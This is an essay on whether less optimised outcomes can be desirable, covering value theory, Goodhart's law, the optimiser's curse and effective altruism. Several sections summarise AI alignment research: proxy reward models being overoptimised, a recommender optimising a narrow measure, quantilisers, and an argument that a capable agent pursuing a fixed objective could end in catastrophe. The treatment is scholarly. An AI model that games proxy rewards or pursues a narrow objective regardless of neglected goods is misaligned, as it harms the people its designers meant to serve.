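# Whether a less optimised outcome can be desirable

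## The argument that wanting less optimisation makes no sense

To optimise something ordinarily means to make it as good as it can be. Merriam-Webster defines *optimize* as "to make as perfect, effective, or functional as possible", and other dictionaries give nearly the same definition. Yet people often speak as if they want less optimisation. They might wish for a town that grew without a plan, a childhood with fewer scheduled hours, or a future for humanity that nobody has designed around a formula. On the dictionary definition, such wishes look confused. If the optimised version of a thing is the best version, a less optimised version is worse, so anyone who wants it wants something worse.

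Whether a less optimised outcome can be desirable is a question in ethics and value theory, the part of philosophy concerned with what makes things good and what it means for one thing to be better than another. The objection that wanting less optimisation makes no sense is an argument with premises, so anyone who rejects its conclusion should be able to say which premise is false. The objection is so short that it can seem to end the discussion before anyone has described the less optimised outcome.

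### The argument in a small case

Suppose a town can afford any one of three plans to refit its library. Plan A fills the ground floor with current bestsellers. Plan B mixes shelves with study tables and a children's room. Plan C keeps a large quiet reading room and the local archive.

An *outcome* is a whole way things could turn out, described as fully as the comparison needs. The outcome of plan A includes who comes to the library and what they read, as well as where the shelves stand. The *feasible set* is the set of outcomes the town can bring about. An *objective function* is a rule that gives each outcome a score, which an optimiser tries to make as high as possible. If the council scores the plans by loans per year, A might get 90,000, B 70,000 and C 40,000. The *optimum* is the feasible outcome with the highest score, here A.

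The *betterness ranking* orders the outcomes from worse to better, everything considered. Suppose that B is best, C is second best and A, the optimum by loans, is worst, because the children's room matters a great deal and anyone can buy a bestseller at the station.

The argument runs as follows.

1. One outcome is more optimised than another only if it is better.
2. To want one outcome rather than another coherently is to rank it as better.
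3. So whoever wants the less optimised outcome ranks the worse outcome as better.

The conclusion does follow. Suppose B is more optimised than C. By premise 1, B is better. By premise 2, a resident who wants C must rank C as better, so she has the order wrong. But this shows only that she is mistaken, as someone might be about which of two hills is higher. To show that she is incoherent, the objector must add that she knows B is more optimised and accepts premise 1. She would then rank both B above C and C above B.

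That addition shows that the argument tacitly assumes a single, complete ranking of outcomes from better to worse, which is the same for everybody and known to the people who want the less optimised outcome. If B and C are not ranked against each other, someone who wants C does not want a worse outcome. If a ranking exists but nobody is sure of it, the charge is again only that the person may be mistaken.

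### Why wanting seems to involve ranking

Premise 2 has a long history. Plato's early dialogues contain the thesis philosophers now call the guise of the good, that whatever an agent desires or pursues, the agent thinks it is in some way good. According to *Guise of the Good* (Tenenbaum 2013), the main argument for this thesis is that acting on purpose is an exercise of reason, so explaining what somebody did means showing what good they saw in it. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrates the thesis with a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose. His listener will look for some respect in which the mud might seem desirable, and if there is none, it is hard to understand him as wanting it at all.

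This thesis alone is too weak for the argument. Somebody who wants library C may see plenty of good in it, such as its quiet, and still agree that B is better overall. Premise 2 is comparative, and the closest claim in the literature is Donald Davidson's principle that an agent who judges that it would be better to do x than y wants to do x more than y. As Tenenbaum notes, it follows that nobody wants x more while thinking y better. The principle does not rule out wanting x more while thinking the two equally good, as a donor might who finds two charities equally deserving and still favours one. Premise 2 as written is therefore slightly too strong. The objector needs only the weaker claim that nobody can coherently want an outcome while judging an available alternative to be better.

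Michael Stocker called the view that only the good attracts "clearly and simply false" (quoted in Boyle and Lavin's *Goodness and Desire*, 2009). In a counterexample from Gary Watson, a squash player has an urge to smash his racket into his winning opponent, though he may see no value at all in doing so. Augustine wrote that he stole a pear because stealing it was wicked. A person with depression may judge many things good but not feel drawn to any of them. Defenders of the view, which is known as the guise of the good, answer that what we desire must appear good to us, but we need not believe that it is good, just as two equal lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Tenenbaum thinks that trading examples leads to a stalemate.

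The stalemate weakens premise 2 less than it might seem to, because the premise is about *coherent* wanting. The squash player's urge is real, but nobody offers it as an example of coherent wanting. In his account of weakness of will, Davidson likewise accepts that people can act against their considered judgement, but he counts them as irrational when they do.

The other support for premise 2 is the fitting-attitude analysis of value, which explains the value of things by the responses they merit. For example, something is admirable if it is fitting to admire it. Rabinowicz (2011), in *Value Relations*, traces the comparative version to Franz Brentano in 1889. On this version, x is better than y just in case one ought to prefer x to y, and the two are equally good just in case one ought to be indifferent between them. A resident who knows that B is better therefore already knows that she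 ought to prefer B, and her preference for C fails by a standard she accepts. She can still prefer C, but her preference is unfitting, which is close to what "coherently" was meant to rule out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* sets out some complications. If a demon will kill you unless you value a cup of mud, you seem to have an excellent reason to value it, but the mud is still worthless. Philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind because it favours the attitude without showing anything good in the object. A resident bribed to want library C has a reason of this kind, so her wanting C is no sign that C is better.

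Partiality is a more serious problem. A friend and a stranger are drowning, a rescuer can save only one, and all else is equal. The two rescues seem equally good outcomes, yet it seems fitting for the rescuer to prefer that the friend lives. In some cases, such a preference can seem fitting even when the preferred outcome is worse. Jonas Olson replies that friendship gives the rescuer a reason for the preference without making it fitting, but it is hard to see why a friend's life should not merit the preference. Michael Smith's view that betterness is relative to the person removes the conflict, but it gives up the single ranking that the argument assumes. According to the encyclopedia, no solution has won wide acceptance. Premise 2 is therefore most secure for someone with no personal stake in the outcomes, and much less secure for someone like the resident whose mother founded the archive.

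### Three meanings of "optimised"

"Optimised" has at least three meanings, and the dictionary definition guarantees Premise 1 on only one of them. The premise looks safer at first because it seems to restate that definition.

An outcome may be *optimised by the true standard*, meaning that it ranks high by whatever really makes outcomes good. In this sense premise 1 is true by definition, and a resident who asks for the less optimised library is asking for the worse one. But the premise gives no guidance, because nobody can tell that B is more optimised than C without first settling that B is better. Nobody can therefore conclude that a plan is the one to want because it is labelled optimised.

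An outcome may instead be *optimised for a measure*, meaning that it ranks high by some stated objective function. Besides the everyday sense of *optimize*, Dictionary.com lists a mathematical one: to find the maximum or minimum of a specified function under certain constraints. The function can be anything, such as weight for an engineer to minimise or library loans for a council to maximise. Whether the result is good depends on how well the function tracks what matters. A measure that people use in place of what they care about is called a proxy. Library A is the most optimised of the three for loans but also the worst, so the resident who prefers B to A wants a less optimised outcome and is not making a mistake.

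Some current disputes about the long-term future use "optimised" in this sense. The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* contrasts two futures with equally many people. In one they live varied lives; in the other they all live copies of a single life, which a designer picked because it scored highest on a wellbeing scale. The institute expects most people to prefer the varied future by a wide margin, and calls the copied life "aggressively optimized". That life is optimised for the wellbeing scale, so preferring variety amounts to preferring the worse future only if total wellbeing on that scale is all that matters. Some philosophers hold something like this, and they may be right. In that case, people who prefer variety are wrong about value, but they have not contradicted themselves.

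Finally, an outcome may be *optimised by a process*, meaning that strong, deliberate search or steering towards a target has shaped it. This sense concerns the outcome's history, so the library's mixed layout would qualify if consultants chose it after comparing four hundred floor plans, but not if a flood closed the basement and the staff carried the children's books upstairs. A strong search can aim at a bad target, so premise 1 is not true by definition here either. Whether it matters in itself that somebody engineered an outcome is an ethical question that the definition of "optimised" doesn't settle.

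The argument is persuasive largely because it switches between these meanings. People who complain of too much optimisation usually have a measure or a process in mind, but the objector replies as though they were complaining about the true standard.

### Measuring optimisation in bits

"More" and "less" optimised can have a precise sense once somebody has fixed a ranking. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed one. Take a preference ordering over the possible outcomes, count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that came about, and compare that number with the total:

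bits of optimisation = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as high in the ranking)

The best of 1,024 outcomes has 10 bits of optimisation, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of the second best of eight outcomes, which has 2 bits because two of the eight are at least as good. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. When there are too many outcomes to count, a probability distribution replaces the count.

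Of the three libraries, the top-ranked one has about 1.58 bits of optimisation, the second about 0.58 and the last zero. A has 1.58 bits and B 0.58 if they are ranked by loans, but B has 1.58 and A zero if they are ranked by how good they are. "More optimised" is therefore incomplete without a ranking, as "further" is without a starting point.

Yudkowsky was mainly interested in processes. The number measures how surprising such a good outcome would be if nothing had steered towards it. A high number is therefore evidence of steering, but not proof, since a random draw from 1,024 outcomes will pick the best one once in 1,024 tries on average. The number also doesn't measure effort. A reader commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but the numbers of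 bits differ enormously.

The measure uses only rank, which is its more important limit when judging whether a less optimised outcome could be acceptable. The second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. With 1,024 outcomes, falling from first place to 512th lowers the score from 10 bits to 1, even if the outcomes are all nearly equal in value and almost nothing is lost. Measuring the loss requires amounts of value, which usually come from comparing gambles. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* applies this method to the long-term future, and calls a future near the best achievable one "eutopia". Eutopia is more than twice as good as some other future if and only if an even chance of eutopia or near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of that other future.

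### The good and the right

The argument concerns what people may coherently want. A claim about what they ought to do requires a further step. Here, "good" and "better" apply to outcomes, while "right" and "wrong" apply to acts. Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of acts depends only on the goodness of outcomes, and in its standard form it requires people to bring about the best available outcome. Without some such view, a ranking of outcomes does not settle what anyone must do. Suppose the council once promised a donor that it would keep the archive. A resident can rank B above C, wish that the council had never made the promise, and still think, without changing her ranking, that the council would act wrongly if it built B.

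Philippa Foot, quoted in Scheffler (1985), traced the appeal of consequentialism to one simple idea, that nobody is ever right to prefer the worse of two states of affairs. This is the moral counterpart of the argument, and it conflates preferring rightly with acting rightly. Foot objected to an earlier step, suggesting that there may be "simply a blank" where consequentialists see the best state of affairs. She observed that the goodness of total states of affairs has no role in Aristotle's moral philosophy or in John Rawls's account of justice. Peter Geach had gone further, holding that nothing is just plain good and that things are good only as the kind of thing they are, such as a good toaster or a good barista.

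The fitting-attitude analysis offers a way to answer Geach because it explains plain goodness in terms of what merits being valued. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as one of the analysis's attractions. But an objector who relies on the analysis to show that a ranking exists must also deal with the problem of partiality.

Replies to the argument reject different parts of it. Critics of crude measures and of relentless search deny premise 1 in the sense of "optimised" they have in mind. People who think partial preferences are fitting deny premise 2 or its extension from wanting to choosing. So do defenders of satisficing, which is choosing an option because it is good enough while knowing that a better one is available. Anyone who doubts that every two outcomes are comparable rejects the complete ranking, and anyone unsure which moral theory is true rejects the assumption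 that we know it. Non-consequentialists, who think that what is right depends on more than the goodness of outcomes, can accept all three numbered lines and deny only that one must always bring about the better outcome.

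## Optimising a measure and making things better

Library A has the most loans but is the worst of the three libraries, so premise 1 is false when "optimised" means optimised for loans. The objector can reply that the council picked a silly measure, and that with a better one the most optimised library would also be the best. The better measure could perhaps combine loans, study hours and children's visits, or carefully rate residents' wellbeing.

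G. E. Moore's *open question argument*, from 1903, bears on this reply. Moore argued that whatever definition of "good" someone proposes, such as "pleasant", a person who understands both terms can still wonder whether a thing that fits the definition is good. By contrast, nobody who understands the word "bachelor" wonders whether bachelors are married. Moore inferred that goodness is a different property from pleasantness, and from anything else that people might put in the definition. Many philosophers think this doesn't follow, because two terms can refer to the same thing even if nobody can tell from their meanings alone. People once wondered whether water was H₂O, for example, and it was. Goodness might therefore still be total wellbeing, despite Moore's argument.

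But a weaker version of his point is enough here. Premise 1 was supposed to follow from what "optimised" means. Yet someone can know exactly how a measure works, and which outcome scores highest on it, and still sensibly ask whether that outcome is good. The answer may be yes, but showing this takes an argument about the measure, and that argument has to cover the strange outcomes a thorough search will find as well as the familiar ones.

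### Alice, Bob and the helicopter

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt gives a deliberately exaggerated example of such a search. Alice, an executive, is going to be late for a meeting in a nearby city. She asks her assistant Bob to get her there as fast as possible, assuming he will work out whether a taxi or a train is quicker. A taxi takes 90 minutes, and the train takes 100, including the wait and the travel at each end. Alice would be content if Bob chose the taxi and stopped searching.

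Bob keeps going. A helicopter could land on the hotel roof and get Alice there in 65 minutes, including the trip to the helipad. A driver willing to break the speed limit could do it in 60. If that driver takes her to the helipad, the trip takes 57 minutes, and if the helicopter picks her up from the nearest patch of open ground, with or without the owner's permission, it takes less than 55. By the end Bob is considering a private jet that takes off from the street outside, with a skydiving instructor to jump with her onto the roof.

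Each plan is faster than the one before, but after the first few they get steadily worse. Alice didn't mention money, the law or her own safety because none of the plans she had in mind put them at risk. Cotton-Barratt also points out that taxis and trains came to mind first because they are common, and they are common because they are usually good ways to travel. The further Bob gets from them, the less this knowledge helps him.

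Cotton-Barratt proposes two remedies, thinking more about the purpose and optimising less hard. He prefers the first, and suggests that it often deserves between 3% and 30% of a task's time. In a toy calculation, he assumes that each doubling of the time spent on reflection makes the work 10% better. If a share *t* of the time goes to reflection and the rest to the work, the result is proportional to *t*^0.14 × (1 − *t*), which is highest when *t* is about 12%. But reflection rarely leads to a complete understanding of the purpose, so he thinks some restraint in optimising is usually wise as well.

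### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed the general problem in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him as saying that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. Most people now know Goodhart's law as the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

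The saying covers several different failures. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who distinguish four:

- In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure only partly reflects the goal. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get tall players, but the tallest are rarely the best, because ability depends on other things too.
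- In *extremal* Goodhart, the link between measure and goal holds over the ordinary range and breaks beyond it. Faster journeys are usually better, but not when they involve a parachute.
- In *causal* Goodhart, the measure and the goal go together although raising the measure does nothing for the goal. Keen readers borrow many books, but a school that makes every child borrow ten books does not thereby produce keen readers.
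- In *adversarial* Goodhart, somebody games the measure. Library staff who fear budget cuts might borrow books they have no intention of reading.

Some of these failures do much more harm than others. *Embedded Agency* says the regressional kind seems the easiest to beat, and some arithmetic shows why.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a funder compares 100 projects whose true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The funder sees only estimates, each equal to the project's true value plus an independent error. The errors follow the same distribution, so an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

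Because true values and errors both vary, the estimates are more spread out than either, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average, so the best-looking project has an estimate of about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5. What is it really worth? The expected true value of a project, given its estimate, is

expected true value = estimate × variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

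Both variances here are 1, so the formula halves every estimate. The project the funder picks is worth about 1.8 on average, which is about 1.8 less than she estimated. This happens even though none of her estimates is biased, because the project won partly because it was good and partly because its error was large and positive.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In its simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero, but the highest of their estimates averages 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the options differ more, because the chooser then picks the truly best one more often. It shrinks more slowly than the paper first reported. When the true values lie one unit apart, the published correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 instead of 0.22. In that case the chooser picks the truly best option 73%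 of the time.

Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking the estimates before acting on them, as the formula above does, and call this "disciplined skepticism". When every estimate is equally unreliable, shrinking lowers the value the funder expects but doesn't change her choice. But it can change her choice when some estimates are noisier than others. An estimate of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while an estimate of 2.4 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 1.92, so the funder should take the project that looked worse. To shrink the estimates, she must know how widely true values vary, which hierarchical Bayesian analysis estimates from the whole set of options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this method, as did the blogger's own paper a year later.

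The curse is a reason for the funder to expect less from her choice. It is sometimes also taken as a reason to search less, but leaving aside the resources that searching takes, a larger search gives her a better project on average. The expected true value of her choice is about 1.1 if she compares ten projects, 1.8 with 100 and 2.3 with a thousand, while a project picked at random would give her 0. Her disappointment grows with the size of the search, but so does the true value she gets. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and likewise conclude that if this were the only kind of Goodhart effect at work, a higher score on the measure would always mean a higher expected true value.

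### When a harder search makes things worse

The errors in that example were normally distributed, and in a normal distribution an error of five standard deviations almost never occurs. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, very large errors are still rare but much more common than in a normal one, and a big enough search will find them.

Suppose one estimate in a thousand also contains a blunder, such as a misplaced decimal point, that adds between 100 and 1,000 to it. If any of the estimates contain blunders, the project with the highest estimate will be one with a blunder. Since blunders are equally likely for good and bad projects, that project's true value will be about zero on average.

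| Projects compared | True value of the winner, ordinary errors | True value of the winner, with rare blunders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 0 |

A funder comparing projects would do best to stop somewhere between 100 and 200. She will probably encounter no blunders among 100 projects, but if she compares 10,000 she almost certainly will, and she might as well have picked a project at random.

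*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the general case, in which a measure equals the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. But if the errors follow a power law, a distribution in which huge values are comparatively common, and their tail is thicker than the goal's, then among the top-scoring options a higher score tends to go with a *lower* true value. If the goal has the thicker tail, an option with a very high score may well have a very high true value.

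Even in the worst row of the table, the funder is no worse off than if she had picked at random. A search can leave people worse off than when they started only if it damages something they already had.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how optimising a measure can make things worse when the measure leaves out some goods and the goods compete for resources. In its example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. The true value of the site is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so more of one good means less of another. The model represents this by capping the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. Wellbeing is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers tell the system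 to maximise revenue plus engagement.

Suppose the site starts with plenty of diversity and wellbeing. The numbers then work out as follows.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | Score on the measure | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising for the measure helps a great deal at first, because the site had too little revenue and engagement. True value peaks at 20, when the four goods are equal. After that, the system takes more from the neglected goods than it adds to the others, and the last 0.1 gained on the measure lowers true value by almost 2. The designers end up with a worse site than they started with, although no estimate was mistaken and nobody gamed the measure.

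True value stops falling at 14.1 because, under the rule of squares, pushing the neglected goods below zero would free no more resources for the other two. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can grow without limit if cutting a neglected good always frees resources and at least one neglected good can fall far enough. Their theorem also requires that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, which is typically true when each additional unit of a good adds less value or takes more resources than the last. Under these conditions, the result holds for any measure that leaves out at least one good, and for any search method. It does depend on the goods competing for resources. If raising revenue took no resources from diversity, optimising a measure that ignored diversity would leave diversity unchanged.

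Their remedies resemble Cotton-Barratt's. The first is to hold the neglected goods fixed while the system improves the others. The second is to revise the measure at short intervals, each time including the goods that matter most at the margin. It works in their model only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Together, the two remedies lead to the best possible outcome in the model. Both are hard to carry out in practice because somebody has to know what the measure leaves out, and designers who knew that might have included it from the start.

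Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach the more drastic conclusion that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed objective about outcomes ends in catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. They compare two robots that know nothing about what people want. One acts at random, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and pursues a randomly chosen objective, so it rearranges the world to suit that objective, and very little that people value is likely to survive. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. The argument relies heavily on the assumption that the vast majority of possible outcomes are close to worthless compared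 with the present. Someone who thinks that many worlds quite unlike ours would also be good has less reason to accept the conclusion.

### A measure that rose while the true score fell

These are models, and real measures may not behave this way. This is difficult to check because the true standard is usually hard to observe, which is why people use a proxy for it.

Gao and colleagues got round this by using a large *reward model* in place of human judgement. A reward model is a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers often use its scores to improve a language model. The large reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the researchers called its scores "gold". They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. These smaller models served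 as the proxies. A language model then wrote *n* answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one that the proxy scored highest, so a larger *n* meant more optimisation against the proxy.

As *n* grew, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. The gold score fitted a simple curve:

gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers differ from what the language model would ordinarily write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical measure of the difference between two distributions. The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks when *d* is α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. The researchers chose the curve using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on searches of up to 60,000 and found that it still held. That sixtyfold increase raised *d* only from about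 2.4 to 3.2.

They think extremal Goodhart explains most of the decline, since heavy optimisation finds answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. In other experiments they had seen language models write very long answers where short ones would have been better, as one would expect if a proxy had learned that longer answers are better but not when that stops being true. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before results got worse. The experiment's main weakness is that the "gold" score also came from a model. The experiment doesn't cover the gap between what people say they prefer in a quick comparison and what is good for them, and that gap could make matters worse.

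How much optimisation can a proxy stand? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate this to the amount of data behind it. If a proxy has learned from *M* comparisons, and the optimiser may move a distance *K* from ordinary behaviour (here the KL divergence itself), then the attainable true gain grows roughly like

√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

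Once *K* passes log *M*, further optimisation brings no more gain and may do harm. More data raises the maximum gain, but very slowly. Doubling that maximum requires quadrupling log *M*, so by this formula a developer with 600 comparisons would need about 130 billion.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true standard and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve of this shape explained 99.2% of the variation in the best attainable gain, while a straight line explained 57.1%. A curve based on log *M* without the square root explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the square-root curve when the comparisons contained random mistakes. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

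### A rule for optimising less hard

"Optimise less hard" is vague advice, since it does not say how much less or what to do instead. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a precise version, the *quantiliser*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The rule is:

1. Start with a set of ordinary actions, weighted by how likely a sensible person would be to take each one.
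2. Rank them by the measure.
3. Draw one at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping the weights.

If *q* is 0.1, the quantiliser draws from the top tenth of actions. Each action in that tenth becomes ten times as likely as it was in the ordinary set, and the rest are never picked. So the expected harm that the measure leaves out is at most ten times its ordinary level, or 1/*q* times in general. Suppose one in 10,000 of the travel plans that ordinary assistants make would get Alice killed. If the fastest plan is one of these, an assistant who maximises speed will always pick it, while one who quantilises with *q* at 0.1 will pick a deadly plan at most once in 1,000 times.

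When errors are ordinary, this safety lowers the average result. In the example with 100 projects, drawing from the top ten gives the funder a true value of about 1.2 on average, whereas taking the winner would give her 1.8. The rule is more useful when errors can be extreme. With 10,000 projects and rare blunders, only about ten of the top thousand contain a blunder, so she still gets about 1.2, while a maximiser gets nothing. She also misses brilliant plans that no ordinary person would think of, because she can only choose from the set she starts with.

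The bound is only as good as that set. *When to use quantilization* defends the underlying assumption on the grounds that people who write down a measure may forget some failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. That seems too hopeful in some cases. If ordinary businesses already pollute a river and the measure omits pollution, a limit of ten times the ordinary harm is not reassuring. Taylor also found that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. The bound weakens quickly over a series of choices. After three separate draws from the top tenth, a particular disastrous sequence can be a thousand times as likely as usual.

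### Whether the fault lies in maximising

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised a similar worry about effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence to look for ways of doing the most good. To maximise something is to put everything else aside for it, and he thinks this is perilous for anyone who isn't sure they are maximising the right thing. Effective altruists want to maximise the good, but they disagree about what it is, partly because they are unsure which moral theory is true, and they cannot measure it reliably. He thought the movement had mostly avoided the damage because its members were moderate people who did not take maximising to an extreme.

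A natural reply is that if lying to donors or exhausting the staff does more harm than good in the long run, someone who correctly maximised the good would do neither. On this view, the pitfalls come from maximising badly, and the solution is to maximise better.

Two of Karnofsky's claims answer this rejoinder. The first is that it holds only if the maximiser is maximising the right thing, which people cannot be sure of. Someone whose idea of the good leaves out friendship can trace every consequence of an act and still get the total value wrong. The second is that the idea of maximising gives people too little guidance on where the pitfalls are. They avoid the pitfalls through good judgement and moderation, which they don't get from that idea, and a growing movement can't rely on every newcomer having these.

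The answers work as practical advice, but they do not refute the rejoinder as a claim about the true standard, because the outcome that ranks highest by that standard has no overlooked pitfalls.

David Manheim, who helped to classify the forms of Goodhart's law, disagrees with Karnofsky's description of the movement on both points. He denies that effective altruism requires maximising. In its usual definition, from the philosopher William MacAskill, only the research part is about how to do the most good with given resources. The practical part is to use the findings to try to improve the world. Manheim also thinks maximising has already done substantial damage. People steer newcomers into a few careers, such as AI safety, whether or not these suit them, and the movement is short of writers, historians and graphic designers even for its own favoured projects. He suspects some people who gave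 up doctorates around 2014 to earn money for charity would now be more useful as professors.

One reader replied that these are complaints about poor maximising, because a movement that maximised well would notice that it needed historians. The reader added that the best charities do far more good than very good ones, and that only people who insist on the best are likely to find them. Manheim accepted that research into new causes is worth paying for. He thought that spending 1% of the movement's giving on it was obviously justified and 10% was defensible, but that 50% was unreasonable now that the movement has examined thousands of options.

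Part of this disagreement is an empirical question about whether the true value of charities has a thicker tail than the errors in people's estimates. If it does, the reader is right and a long search for the best charity is worthwhile. If the errors have the thicker tail, a charity that looks a hundred times better than its rivals has probably been overestimated.

Both sides want the outcome that does more good. Manheim wants less maximising because he expects better results from it, just as Alice prefers the taxi because the parachute is a worse way to arrive. The objector can accept this and still hold that it makes no sense to want an outcome that is less optimised by the true standard. Every reason so far for optimising less depends on a flaw in the measure or in someone's understanding of the purpose. A person who would reject the best-scoring future even on a perfect measure, perhaps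 because she values things that nobody designed, needs a different argument.

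## When being optimised makes an outcome worse

She might argue that two outcomes can be exactly alike and still differ in value because of how they came about. She may think a wood that seeded itself is worth more than one that a landscape architect planted with the same trees in the same places. If she is right, strong and deliberate steering can make an outcome worse even when it aims at a good target and hits it. Premise 1 would then be false of outcomes optimised by a process.

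A fair test of whether being optimised makes an outcome worse compares outcomes that differ only in how they came about. Many complaints about planning are about the outcome itself. People who find planned towns dreary, for example, would presumably be happy with a planned town that had lively streets.

### The most comfortable chair

The economist Amartya Sen supplied a vocabulary for describing outcomes in a way that includes how they came about. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) imagines a guest at a garden party who spots the most comfortable chair. She would be delighted if the host sat her in it. But if the host leaves the choice to her, she takes a plainer chair, because it would be greedy to rush for the best one.

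If we describe the possibilities only by who ends up in which chair, the guest seems muddled, because she prefers the comfortable chair and could have it but leaves it. Sen calls this kind of end state a *culmination outcome*. A *comprehensive outcome* also includes the process of choosing, particularly who chose. The guest likes it best when the host gives her the comfortable chair, next best when she picks a plain one, and least when she grabs the comfortable one. Her favourite isn't available once the host has left the choice to her, so she maximises over the remaining comprehensive outcomes by picking a plain chair.

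So an outcome can include its own history, but the chair example shows only that some facts about the choice matter. The third outcome is bad because the guest put herself before the others. If she had searched the garden for ten minutes to find the best chair for a frail uncle, she would have optimised much harder, and nobody would think the result worse for it.

### A replica landscape

The philosopher Robert Elliot came closer to a pure test in his 1982 paper *Faking Nature*, where he disputes an argument that mining companies make. A company wants to dig up some coastal dunes for their minerals and promises to rebuild them afterwards with the same contours and plants. The company argues that if it keeps the promise, nothing of value will be missing.

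Elliot replied that the rebuilt dunes would be a kind of forgery. A perfect copy of a Vermeer is less valuable than the original, even if no expert can tell them apart, because Vermeer didn't paint it. In another of his examples, you treasure a beautiful bone carving until you learn that its maker killed someone to get the bone. The carving looks the same as before, but you value it differently, and you don't seem to be making a mistake. Likewise, he thought, part of the value of wild dunes comes from their unbroken connection with a past that people did not shape.

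The company wrecked the dunes and then rebuilt them by design. To consider the rebuilding separately, suppose a storm washes the dunes away and volunteers put them back. Many people would still value the original dunes more, but probably by less, which suggests that some of the objection to the company's replica was an objection to the mining.

In the comparison with art, the original is also no less steered than the copy, because Vermeer planned his paintings with great care. The original is better because of its particular history, which includes a great deal of deliberate control. Elliot's examples are good evidence that history can matter to value, but they do not show that steering lowers it, except perhaps for things, such as wilderness, that we value partly for being wild.

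### Goods that vanish when somebody aims at them

The social theorist Jon Elster, in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, described *states that are essentially by-products*, which come about only as a side effect of doing something else. An insomniac who tries hard to sleep stays awake, and someone who obeys the order "be spontaneous" is not being spontaneous.

The best-known case is what Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, called the paradox of hedonism. People who think constantly about their own pleasure get less of it than people who become absorbed in a game, a friend or a piece of work. Sidgwick did not think this refuted hedonism, because a sensible hedonist would learn to forget about pleasure for most of the day and so get more of it.

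His answer also applies to many of Elster's cases. The insomniac, for example, can take a pill. Such cases show that aiming *directly* at an outcome often fails, which is a reason to pursue it differently. A planner who understood this would schedule fewer hours of a child's day to make the child happier. These cases fail the test because the end states differ.

A few cases are harder to explain away. You can't arrange a surprise party for yourself, however skilled you are, because it is only a surprise party if you didn't arrange it. Friendship may be partly like this. Suppose a wealthy man pays a firm to find someone and adjust her tastes until she enjoys his company. Her enjoyment is sincere, and the two then behave exactly as friends do. If he still lacks something he wanted, it is that she come to like him without his arranging it. Steering does seem to remove something good here, although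 someone may reply that the problem is what he did to *her*.

### Sandel on gifts

The political philosopher Michael Sandel made a related argument against genetic enhancement in his 2004 essay *The Case against Perfection*. He held that we should regard our talents and our children partly as gifts. Parents who accept a child as she comes show what Sandel, borrowing from the theologian William F. May, called "openness to the unbidden". He thought the main thing wrong with enhancement was the drive to mastery that parents show when they order a child's traits in advance. He did not object to medicine, which he saw as restoring natural capacities rather than trying to override them.

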